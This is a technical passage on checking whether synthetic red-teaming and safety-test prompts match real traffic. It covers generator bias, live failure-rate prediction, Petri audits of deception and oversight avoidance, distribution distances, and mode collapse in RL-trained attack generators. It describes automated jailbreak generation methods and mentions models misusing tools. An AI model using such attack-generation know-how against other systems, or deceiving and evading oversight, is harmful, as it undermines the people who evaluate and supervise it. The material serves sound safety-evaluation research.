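Question format also affected the results. When Majurski and Matuszek combined questions from five generators, rank correlation was 0.91 for multiple-choice questions and 0.61 for open-ended ones, although they write that none of their findings depended on format. Most safety tests use open-ended responses, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. The result for Llama-4-Maverick also needs some caution, because the same model had rewritten most of the human questions used for comparison. Majurski and Matuszek report that using other models for the rewriting made little difference.

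Models may also do better on questions from their own family. Maheshwari and colleagues measure this with a bias factor. Let $s_{K,G}$ be the score of model $K$ on data from generator $G$, and $\bar s_G$ the average score of all $N$ models on that data. When the same models serve as generators, the bias factor of model $K$ is

$$b_K=(s_{K,K}-\bar s_K)-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{G\neq K}(s_{K,G}-\bar s_G).$$

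Suppose a model scores 4 points above average on its own questions and 1 point above average on questions from other generators. Its bias factor is 3 points, or 0.03. Subtracting the averages corrects for some generators writing easier questions than others.

They conclude that smaller models tend to favour their own data, but their figures support this only weakly. Mixtral-8x7B had the highest average bias factor, 0.061, and most of it came from a single dataset of tweets. Llama-3-8B did slightly worse on its own data than on other models' data, and GPT-4o showed more bias than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In the study by Gill and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions but gained only 3 points on CondaQA, far less than GPT-4o. Evaluators should therefore check for bias towards the generator's family, but its size and direction are hard to predict.

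The direction is even less certain for attack prompts. A model may write the kinds of attack that its own safety training covers, which would make its family look safer. But if the evaluator keeps only prompts that succeed against a stand-in model, the set may target weaknesses in the stand-in's family and make that family look less safe.

Using several generators makes these effects visible. In *BenchBench*, Zheng (2026) has several models write tests and a panel of models answer all of them, then tabulates the results with a row for each test writer and a column for each answering model. The table shows whether a model family does unusually well or badly on prompts it wrote. Zheng also found that models' ability to answer questions correlated only moderately with their ability to write tests (rank correlation of about 0.37), so the most capable model available may not write the best test.

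### Predicting live failure rates from old conversations

Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, could compare test results with failure rates in ChatGPT itself. In June 2026 they reported how well WildChat, the public log from 2023 and 2024, predicted recent models' behaviour there. They sampled about 100,000 conversations and had five models write a new final reply to each. The models were o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

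GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in 19 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as help with violence or biological weapons, and eight cover other misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or hiding uncertainty. The researchers compared these rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations per model. The test was large enough to pick up rare failures, because a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000.

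For 95% of the predictions, the error was at most a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). At that limit, a prediction of 0.01% could mean a true rate as low as 0.0009% or as high as 0.11%. The average error was a factor of 3.6, and it rose only to 4.0 when the judge could not see the models' private reasoning, which outside evaluators usually cannot see either. For hidden uncertainty, however, the error roughly tripled without that reasoning.

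The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65, but failure rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so a test can do fairly well just by showing which kinds of failure are common. To see whether WildChat could distinguish between models, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each category. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 over 18 categories. For comparison, swapping the first and third of five models gives 0.6 and puts three of the ten pairs in the wrong order. So WildChat contains information about which models fail more often, but it would be an unreliable way to choose between two similar models on a single category.

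Predictions were much worse for six categories related to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer tasks. Multiplicative errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations and contains few such tasks. However, it reproduced one tool-related failure at close to the real rate for GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its search tool as a calculator.

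These results show how well older real conversations can substitute for current traffic, but not that synthetic prompts would do as well, because people wrote the WildChat prompts and the researchers sampled them without selecting for difficulty. An evaluator can still use the results as a target for synthetic sets. A set that predicts live failure rates to within a factor of 3 or 4 on average is about as accurate as real conversations that are two or three years old.

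Real prompts can still give misleading results if the evaluator selects only difficult ones. OpenAI keeps a test set of production prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether this set could predict if a type of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. For failures whose live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for a uniform sample of recent conversations. Prompts in many synthetic sets are also selected because they cause failures, so scores on those sets may predict changes in live use just as poorly.

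A comparison like this also needs a simple baseline, because a synthetic set could look accurate only because little changed between two models. Williams and colleagues used the previous model's failure rates as their baseline prediction. For GPT-5.4, their simulation beat this baseline in only 11 of 20 categories. It did better where the failure rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, winning in 8 of 11 such categories.

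Errors can also come from the test environment. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its search tool as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they took prompts from GPT-5.4's live traffic and had it answer them in the test environment. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the test and live environments, such as how the simulated tools behaved. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An evaluator who tests agents should therefore run some real prompts through the same environment before attributing a mismatch to the synthetic prompts.

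### Agreement with Petri's synthetic audits

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with a fully synthetic test, Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a language model creates long conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or attempts to avoid oversight. They took 10,000 WildChat prompts, collected replies from 15 models made by four companies, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of categories.

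Petri scores had been published for 11 of the models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This agreement was surprising because many WildChat conversations are short and ordinary, and 3% of the sample consisted of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll give two possible explanations but do not know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that also shows in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts, excessive compliance and poor judgement about when to refuse. In that case, both tests would measure general quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about the serious misbehaviour that Petri was designed to find.

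One way to find out would be to rank the models on Petri's most serious scenarios alone and compare that ranking with WildChat's. Comparing models released at about the same time would also help. Models have improved over the years on both tests, so much of the order could match just because newer models score better than older ones.

An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies and might have favoured other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the test with o3 as the judge and found almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.971. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could share this bias.

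The comparison is good evidence that a synthetic test can rank a varied group of models much as real prompts do. It doesn't show that the synthetic test would do so within a single category, where WildChat's own agreement with live traffic was much weaker. It also doesn't show how often any of the models would fail in use.

### What a higher failure rate means

Rashid and colleagues, whose failure rates differed between human-written and synthetic questions, also give enough detail to compare rankings. Their pipeline writes questions from a detailed list of topics and information from published documents. These are the failure rates of all four unnamed target models, as scored by a judge model:

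| | Human-written | Generic synthetic | Their pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, Model A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| Medical advice, Model B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| Medical advice, Model C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |
| Medical advice, Model D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% |
| Self-harm, Model A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Self-harm, Model B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| Self-harm, Model C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
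| Self-harm, Model D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% |

On self-harm, the models ranked in the same order on the pipeline's questions as on the human-written ones, but their failure rates were 1.6 to 5.1 times as high. On medical advice, the failure rates were closer, at 1.0 to 1.8 times as high, but the rank correlation was only 0.4. Model C had the lowest failure rate on the human-written medical questions and the second highest on the pipeline's. The generic questions matched the human-written ones less closely, with medical failure rates one-half to one-sixth as high and a rank correlation of about −0.7. With only four models, all of these correlations are imprecise.

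Rashid and colleagues count a higher failure rate as a sign of a better dataset. This makes sense when the goal is to find failures, because an evaluator gets more examples to study from the same number of prompts. But a higher rate improves an estimate of the true failure rate only if the human-written questions understate it, and the study has no live traffic to check this. The human-written medical questions came partly from a project designed to expose harms and biases, and the self-harm questions came from work on detecting suicidal thoughts in online forums.

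Part of the increase could come from a different mix of prompts, as in the earlier example of role-play and encoded attacks, even if no prompt is harder. The pipeline varies the type of user by design, and for one target model, questions framed as coming from researchers and healthcare professionals contributed most to the unsafe answers on self-harm.

An evaluator can separate these effects by labelling both sets by topic and type of user, then comparing failure rates within each group. If the rates match, the overall difference comes from the mix of topics and users, and reweighting the synthetic results can correct it. If the synthetic prompts still cause more failures within groups, their wording or details are probably harder for the model. The evaluator would then need real prompts to check whether people write that way.

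The judge may also treat the sets differently. Reviewers who checked 700 of the study's examples found errors in 60, or 8.6%. That rate is high relative to self-harm failure rates of 2% to 10%, and the researchers do not break the errors down by dataset. When they scored the self-harm answers with three guard models instead, one flagged 4.16% of answers to the generic questions and 4.21% of answers to the pipeline's questions, a much smaller difference than the original judge had found. An evaluator should therefore have people check responses from both sets before concluding that one is harder.

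### Running the comparison on attack prompts

Before testing, the evaluator should decide how much disagreement is acceptable. It is a common mistake to treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that the two sets agree. With few real prompts, even a large difference may not be significant.

An equivalence test requires positive evidence that synthetic and real scores agree. The evaluator sets a margin and accepts the synthetic set only if the whole confidence interval for the difference in scores falls inside it. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this test to check 282 synthetic examples of documents that contradict each other, created because there were only 27 natural ones. Models recognised the contradiction in 36.0% of the natural examples and 32.2% of the synthetic ones, and the confidence interval for the difference fell within the paper's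 margin of 20 percentage points.

That margin is too wide to be very reassuring. With a real rate of 36%, it would allow a synthetic rate of 20% if the samples were large enough. For failure rates of 1% or 2%, it would allow almost any error that matters. A ratio works better for rare failures. If the evaluator will accept an error of up to a factor of 2, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates should lie between 0.5 and 2. Even if the observed rates are identical, this takes about 16 failures in each set, or 800 prompts per set at a failure rate of 2%. Most evaluators will not have that many real attacks in every category, so they may have to combine categories or accept a wider margin.

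The models should come from several families and include some that are close in safety, because a test that only separates very good models from very bad ones is of little use to most developers. Several generators should write the synthetic prompts, and the evaluator should report rank correlation and multiplicative error for each generator and each category. If the errors follow a stable pattern across earlier models, the evaluator can use that pattern to adjust the rates for a new model. Williams and colleagues did this with their difficult prompts by fitting a line between past test scores and live rates, but the uniform sample still gave better estimates in six of nine categories.

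Real attacks add a complication that MMLU questions do not have, because people write them with particular models in mind. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the distributions of attacks on models A and B, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ the models' chances of failing on a prompt. The comparison that matters in deployment is between

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_A}[h_A(x)]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_B}[h_B(x)],$$

but a shared reference sample tests both models on the same prompts. If the sample consists of forum jailbreaks for ChatGPT, an OpenAI model may look weak because attackers designed the prompts to beat it, or strong because OpenAI has since trained against them. A synthetic set that agrees with this sample may only have reproduced the same bias.

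The evaluator can check for this bias by grouping the real attacks by target model and ranking all the models on each group. If a model's rank changes sharply on attacks aimed at it, the real attacks do not provide a single ranking for the synthetic prompts to match, and the evaluator should report agreement with each group separately.

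## Measuring the distance between synthetic and real prompts

An evaluator can also compare the synthetic prompts with the reference sample without training a guard classifier or running a target model. Several measures reduce the difference between two sets of prompts to one number. They are quick to compute and need no labels, so they are convenient for comparing many generators. *SynthTextEval*, a toolkit by Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025), includes this kind of comparison alongside checks of usefulness, fairness and privacy.

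### Turning prompts into vectors

Most of these measures start by converting each prompt into an embedding, and the choice of embedding determines which differences they can detect. MAUVE, one of the measures below, groups similar embeddings. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that these groups were sensitive to changes in a text's syntax or coherence, but not to several surface-level changes. That insensitivity is helpful when the surface differences are trivial, but some attacks work because of odd spacing or an added string of characters.

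Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that semantic embeddings mostly reflect what a person talks about and lose much of how they say it. They suggest using a language model's full internal state instead when training a classifier to tell real users from simulated ones. The same problem was noted earlier for plain requests and role-plays on the same subject. An evaluator should repeat each comparison with at least two embeddings. If the results disagree, the sets probably differ in a way that only one of the embeddings captures.

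### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar prompts are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent real prompts, $Y$ and $Y'$ two independent synthetic ones, and $k$ a function that scores the similarity of two embeddings. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)].$$

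Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 between two real prompts, 0.60 between two synthetic prompts, and 0.45 between a real and a synthetic prompt. MMD² is then 0.50 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be equal and MMD² would be zero.

The function $k$ is called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

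which gives 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how fast it falls. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the usual rule, which sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between all pairs of items. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. A simpler kernel can miss differences. The linear kernel, for example, compares only the average embedding of each set.

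Small samples can make MMD² look too large if the evaluator counts each prompt's similarity to itself, which is always 1 under a Gaussian kernel. If different prompts have an average similarity of 0.5, two samples of 30 from the same source would have an average MMD² of about 0.033. The unbiased version in *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) omits these self-comparisons.

To check whether an MMD² value could be due to chance, the evaluator can pool the prompts, repeatedly split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and compute MMD² for each split. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes this as a permutation test. If the original value is higher than 95% of the values from the random splits, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same. As with failure rates, a lower value does not show that the distributions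 match. Showing that would require an equivalence test.

There is no general threshold for a good MMD, because the value depends on the kernel and the embedding. In Kaur's comparison, the distances between two attack benchmarks and ordinary queries look small, at 0.014 to 0.020, but the benchmarks were about as far from each other. The distance between two halves of the real prompts would give a baseline for judging such values.

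### Classifier two-sample tests and proxy A-distance

Another approach is to train a classifier, here called a discriminator, to tell real prompts from synthetic ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic prompts and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
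3. Train the discriminator on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

If the two distributions are the same, no discriminator can do better than guessing. With $n$ test prompts, its accuracy then follows approximately a normal distribution,

$$\mathcal{N}\left(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{1}{4n}\right).$$

With 200 test prompts, the standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points, so accuracy has to exceed about 55.8% to be significant at the 5% level. Again, all copies of a template should go in the same part.

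Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the method on machine learning papers from five pairs of topics. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial, while a standard MMD test did so in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair. The prompts that the discriminator classifies most confidently also show where the sets differ, and a simple discriminator can show which words or features it used to tell them apart.

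Proxy A-distance (PAD) turns the discriminator's error rate $\varepsilon$ into a distance. Chen and Zhong (2025), in *SYNQUE*, use

$$\text{PAD}=1-2\varepsilon.$$

A discriminator with 4% error gives a PAD of 1 − 2(0.04) = 0.92, close to the maximum of 1, and one with 50% error gives 0. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses the older form, $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which gives 1.84 for the first discriminator, so a report should state which version it uses.

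The two sets must be the same size. With 9,000 synthetic prompts and 1,000 real ones, a discriminator that labels every prompt synthetic has an error rate of 10% and a PAD of 0.80 without learning anything. A PAD near zero can also mislead if the discriminator is too weak or has too little training data to detect the differences.

PAD is closely related to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. If real attacks use encoded text 10% of the time and synthetic ones use it 50% of the time, the total variation distance is at least 0.40. Given equal numbers of real and synthetic prompts, the best possible discriminator has an accuracy of

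$$\frac{1+\text{TV}(P,Q)}{2},$$

so its PAD on the scale from 0 to 1 is exactly the total variation distance. Apart from sampling error, an actual discriminator can only give a lower figure.

### MAUVE

*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduces a score for comparing machine-written text with human text. The score drops when the generator writes things people rarely write or omits things they do write.

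The program embeds all the texts, groups them into clusters and counts how many from each set fall into each cluster. It then treats $P$ and $Q$ as the two sets of cluster shares and mixes them in different proportions,

$$M_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q,\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

For each mixture, it computes how far $Q$ and $P$ are from it using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when something common in the first distribution is rare in the second. This gives one point on a curve,

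$$\left(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\|M_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\|M_\lambda)}\right),$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve. It equals 1 when the cluster shares match exactly and approaches 0 when the sets have no clusters in common.

The scale has fixed ends, but the values between them depend heavily on the settings. According to the documentation for Pillutla and colleagues' software, MAUVE is best used to compare generators under identical settings, and a score means less on its own. The documentation also recommends at least a few thousand texts on each side, because small samples give scores that are too high. In its demonstration, 100 human texts and 100 texts from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, score 0.9917. Few evaluators have several thousand real attacks of one kind, and the largest forum collection described earlier had only 1,405 human-written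 jailbreaks.

Comparisons between real samples show how much a good score can vary. *GEMCo* (2026) repeatedly split 124 real counselling conversations in half and compared the human counsellors' replies in the two halves. The average score was only 0.818. A model fine-tuned on stand-in counselling data scored 0.742, which was therefore close to the best achievable, while an off-the-shelf model scored 0.214. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), real users scored 0.924 on coding tasks and 0.955 on writing tasks when compared with other real users, so a score of 0.82, which would be excellent in the counselling study, would be poor there.

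Kang and colleagues used MAUVE to compare language models as simulated users. They gave each model the start of a real conversation from Reddit, WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M and had it write the person's next message. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, scored 0.95 to 0.97 on all three sources. Models trained to follow instructions scored much lower. When such a model only selected from messages written by a base model, the scores stayed near the base model's.

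This suggests that a developer who wants realistic prompts should consider using a base model to generate them, or at least to write the candidates. But the models in this test were continuing a real conversation, which gave them a lot of information about the person's subject and style. A generator that starts from a written policy lacks that information. The two chat logs also contain mostly ordinary use, so the scores are weak evidence of how well base models would imitate attackers.

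### Perplexity under a model of real prompts

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If $\pi$ is the model and $x_1,\ldots,x_N$ are the tokens (words or parts of words) in a prompt, then

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 40 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely options.

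Hu and colleagues built their fidelity score on this measure. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on real user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, then computed the perplexity of the real and generated prompts under the tuned model. For each of the 14 categories in their safety policy, they divided the real perplexity by the generated one, and they averaged the results:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac1{14}\sum_{p=1}^{14}\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{real}}}{\text{PPL}_{p}}.$$

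If the real prompts have a perplexity of 40 and the generated ones 80, the ratio is 0.5. The real prompts should not be ones used to tune the model, because their perplexity would be unusually low and the generated prompts would look worse than they are.

Hu and colleagues say that realism, coverage and diversity compete when a developer has a fixed amount of computing power. Here, coverage is the share of policy categories in which more than 10% of generated prompts succeed, and diversity is the number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts. They measured all three for several versions of their generator:

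| What the generator was tuned for | Categories covered, of 14 | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 9 | 196 | 0.475 |
| Success | 13 | 182 | 0.433 |
| Success and variety | 12 | 346 | 0.436 |
| Success and realism | 12 | 169 | 0.553 |
| Success, variety and realism | 12 | 321 | 0.506 |

Among the tuned versions, the one with the most realistic prompts had the least variety, and the one that covered the most categories had the lowest fidelity. Tuning for all three goals still improved every measure compared with no tuning.

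A fidelity of 0.5 is hard to interpret. ShareGPT contains mostly ordinary requests, so real attacks would probably also score below 1. Without the score for a set of real attacks, an evaluator can't tell whether the generated prompts score 0.5 because they are stilted or because they look like attacks.

The score also has a more basic weakness, which is that it can reward repetition. Suppose the real prompts have a perplexity of 40 and one very typical request has a perplexity of 25. A generator that returns this request 1,000 times gets a fidelity of 40/25 = 1.6, higher than the real prompts themselves. Leaving aside prompt length, the reason is that

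$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[-\log\pi(x)]=H(Q)+\text{KL}(Q\|\pi),$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the generator's output, a measure of its variety. A generator can lower the left side by writing more like real users, but also by writing fewer different things. Hu and colleagues avoid rewarding simple repetition by removing near-duplicates and reporting diversity separately. Anyone who uses the fidelity score alone needs a similar safeguard.

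Reversing the comparison addresses this problem in principle. If the evaluator tunes a model on the synthetic prompts and measures its perplexity on the real ones, a generator that repeats itself will score badly because the model was tuned on so little variety. But when Chen and Zhong tried a version of this on database questions, the score had almost no relation to how useful the synthetic data was for training, with an average correlation of about −0.1.

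### Whether distances predict useful training data

Chen and Zhong tested whether distance measures could replace running a TSTR test on every synthetic dataset. This could help a developer who has, for example, 30 synthetic datasets but only a few unlabeled real examples. Chen and Zhong ranked synthetic datasets by each measure, trained a model on every dataset, and checked whether the models trained on the highest-ranked datasets performed best on real data.

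The four tasks were judging the sentiment of financial tweets, turning questions into database queries (text-to-SQL), classifying images, and navigating websites. The table gives the average rank correlation between each measure and performance on real data. Positive values mean the measure tended to rank the more useful datasets higher.

| Measure | Sentiment | Text-to-SQL | Images | Web navigation |
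|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| PAD | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| MAUVE | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.09 |
| Spread of the synthetic set alone | 0.68 | 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.11 |
| Comparison by a language model | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The distances were moderately useful for sentiment and text-to-SQL. In the most successful case, a database about an app store, models answered 30.4% of real questions correctly on average across all the synthetic training datasets, and 38.4% across the three that MMD or MAUVE ranked highest. The paper's abstract presents this as an average gain for text-to-SQL, but it comes from one of three databases. Across all three, the largest increase was from 37.8% to 43.8%, with MAUVE. The app store database also had only 60 real questions, so a gain of eight percentage points is about five questions.

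The spread of the synthetic embeddings, which is calculated without real data, had the highest correlation on sentiment. For those datasets, variety may have mattered more than closeness to real tweets. The text-to-SQL result for spread is less certain, because the paper reports a correlation of about 0.5 in one analysis and about −0.5 in another, even though the measure does not depend on the real sample.

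The number of real examples made a large difference. On text-to-SQL, increasing it from 25 to 50 raised the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.67 for MAUVE and from 0.16 to 0.59 for PAD. MMD's rose less, from 0.40 to 0.57, so MMD may be the safer choice when real prompts are very scarce.

On web navigation, none of the embedding measures had a correlation above 0.11. Chen and Zhong suggest that a single vector can't hold enough detail about a long series of observations and actions. In their alternative, one language model describes how samples from the two sets differ, and another scores each synthetic example against that description. This method's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15.

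The correlations may be low simply because the datasets differed little in quality. For each website, Chen and Zhong made the five synthetic datasets by randomly dividing a single collection, which would leave little difference for any measure to predict. Even choosing the three best-ranked datasets raised the success rate only from 25.8% to at most 26.5%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well embedding measures would work on long agent tasks if the datasets came from different generators.

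None of the four tasks is adversarial (people don't write financial tweets to fool a sentiment classifier, for example), and the real examples came from the same source as the test data. A developer could run the same kind of study on attack prompts by generating 20 datasets, measuring their distances from a reference sample, and checking whether the closest ones train the guard models that perform best on attacks from a held-out source. A high correlation would show only that distance predicts how useful a dataset is for training, so the developer would also need to check whether closer datasets give more accurate failure rates.

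### A missing family that barely changes the distance

A synthetic set can be extremely close to real attacks by all of these measures and still miss every failure. Suppose that one attack family makes up 2% of real attacks and that a generator reproduces the other 98% perfectly, in the right proportions, but never writes anything from this family. The total variation distance is

$$\text{TV}(P,Q)=0.02.$$

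The best possible discriminator therefore has an accuracy of (1 + 0.02)/2 = 51%. A test set of 500 real and 500 synthetic prompts would contain about ten from the missing family, which the discriminator would correctly label real. It can't reliably tell the rest apart. If it labels them all synthetic, it gets the 500 synthetic prompts right and the other 490 real ones wrong, so 510 of its 1,000 labels are correct.

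With 1,000 test prompts, that result is indistinguishable from chance, because guessing averages 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and significance at the 5% level requires about 52.6%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power, even this perfect discriminator would reach significance only about 16% of the time. An evaluator would need about 7,700 synthetic and 7,700 real test prompts to reach it 80% of the time, plus more to train the discriminator.

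Now suppose that the target model fails on half of the prompts in the missing family and on no others. The true failure rate is

$$0.02\times0.5=1\%,$$

but the rate on the synthetic prompts is zero, however many the evaluator generates. The other measures would not reveal the problem either:

| Measure | Perfect match | After removing the 2% family |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible discriminator's accuracy | 50% | 51% |
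| PAD, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| MMD² with a Gaussian kernel | 0 | 0.0008 at most |
| MAUVE with $c=5$ | 1 | About 0.995 or higher |
| Target model's failure rate | 1% | 0% |

These are the values for unlimited samples. MMD² is especially insensitive because it shrinks with the square of the missing share. If $F$ is the distribution of prompts in the missing family, then

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=0.02^2\times\text{MMD}^2(F,Q),$$

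and with a Gaussian kernel the last term can't exceed 2. The MAUVE figure assumes that the family has clusters to itself. If its prompts share clusters with other attacks, the score is even closer to 1. The perplexity ratio can actually improve. If the missing attacks use strange wording or encoded text, leaving them out makes the synthetic prompts more predictable than the real ones, which raises the ratio above 1.

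MAUVE weights each kind of prompt by how common it is, so a synthetic dataset can score well while missing a rare kind that a safety evaluator may care about most. MAUVE does penalize severe mode collapse. Kang and colleagues point out that a model can't get a high score by writing only a narrow subset of what people write, because most of the human text would be missing.

Total variation does limit how wrong a failure rate can be. Because a model's chance of failing on any prompt lies between 0 and 1,

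$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[h(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[h(x)]\right|\le\text{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the total variation distance between the synthetic and real prompts is 0.02, the synthetic failure rate is within two percentage points of the true one. This is accurate enough when the true rate is 30%, but not when it is 1% or less. Evaluators can't use a measured PAD to bound this error, because an actual discriminator may miss differences and underestimate the distance.

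The sample in this example contains about ten real prompts from the missing family and no synthetic ones. If the evaluator had decided in advance to count that family, this split would be convincing evidence of a gap, since it would happen by chance only about one time in 500. The discriminator's overall accuracy hides the gap because the other 990 prompts add noise. Evaluators can look for such gaps with measures such as recall and coverage, which are based on whether each real prompt has synthetic prompts near it.

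### Large distances that do not change the results

The measured distance can also be large when the failure rates on the two sets are equal. Suppose a program adds a line break to the end of every synthetic prompt, no real prompt ends with one, and the prompts are otherwise identically distributed. A discriminator that reads the raw text can separate the sets perfectly, so PAD is 1. If the target model responds the same way with or without the line break, the failure rates will still be equal. An embedding that ignores line breaks would give an MMD of zero for the same data.

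An evaluator who finds a high PAD should therefore check what the discriminator relied on, remove trivial differences in spacing, quotation marks and punctuation from both sets, and retrain the discriminator. Some formatting affects how models respond, so the evaluator should also run the target model on the same prompts with and without each difference. If the failure rate changes, the synthetic prompts need to match the real ones in that respect.

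Some distance may be desirable. *Evaluating Synthetic Data Generation from User Generated Text* (Chim, Ive and Liakata, 2025), which studies synthetic versions of social media posts and similar text, uses divergence from the original as a proxy for privacy and also measures whether style and meaning are preserved. A generator that has memorised private logs can score well on style and meaning while exposing users' messages, so a developer who works from such logs should check for copied passages before treating a very small distance as a good sign.

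## Measuring diversity and looking for hidden mode collapse

A generator's training can cause it to omit whole attack families, and the distances in the previous section barely change if those families are rare. Diversity measures test for this loss of variety more directly. Some use only the synthetic prompts, while others also need the reference sample.

### Why generators collapse

Developers often train a generator by reinforcement learning. The generator writes prompts, a judge gives each one a reward $r(x)$ based on how harmful the target model's response is, and training makes highly rewarded prompts more likely. If $Q$ is the distribution of the generator's prompts, the goal is

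$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[r(x)].$$

This objective does not reward variety. Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.25. The generator gets the highest average reward by writing the first one every time, even though the second is nearly as good. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe the usual result, in which the generator finds a few high-reward patterns and repeats them instead of exploring.

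Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's original distribution, $Q_0$. The objective that Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, give for this kind of training is

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[r(x)]-\lambda\,\text{KL}(Q\|Q_0),$$

and the best generator then has $Q(x)\propto Q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$. If the original model wrote the three prompts equally often, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives the best prompt 62% of the output and the next best 38%, with almost nothing left for the third. A $\lambda$ of 0.01 gives the best prompt 99%, so a weak penalty does little to prevent collapse.

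The alternative is to train the generator to write each prompt in proportion to its reward:

$$Q(x)=\frac{r(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}r(x').$$

The three prompts then make up 45%, 42.5% and 12.5% of the output. The average reward drops from 0.90 to about 0.80, but the evaluator sees all three. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are trained to produce outputs in proportion to their reward. They can be unstable because $Z$, a sum over every possible prompt, is hard to estimate. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating it by comparing prompts in pairs. If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the generator should be twice as likely to write it.

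They had each of several generators write 1,024 prompts for a small Qwen model, then grouped the successful prompts by the similarity of their embeddings. The number of groups is their count of distinct attacks:

| Generator | Success rate | Successful prompts | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation (PPO) | 91.7% | 939 | 3 |
| PPO with a bonus for novelty | 36.8% | 376 | 4 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 93.8% | 960 | 18 |
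| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 948 | 134 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 677 | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 75 |

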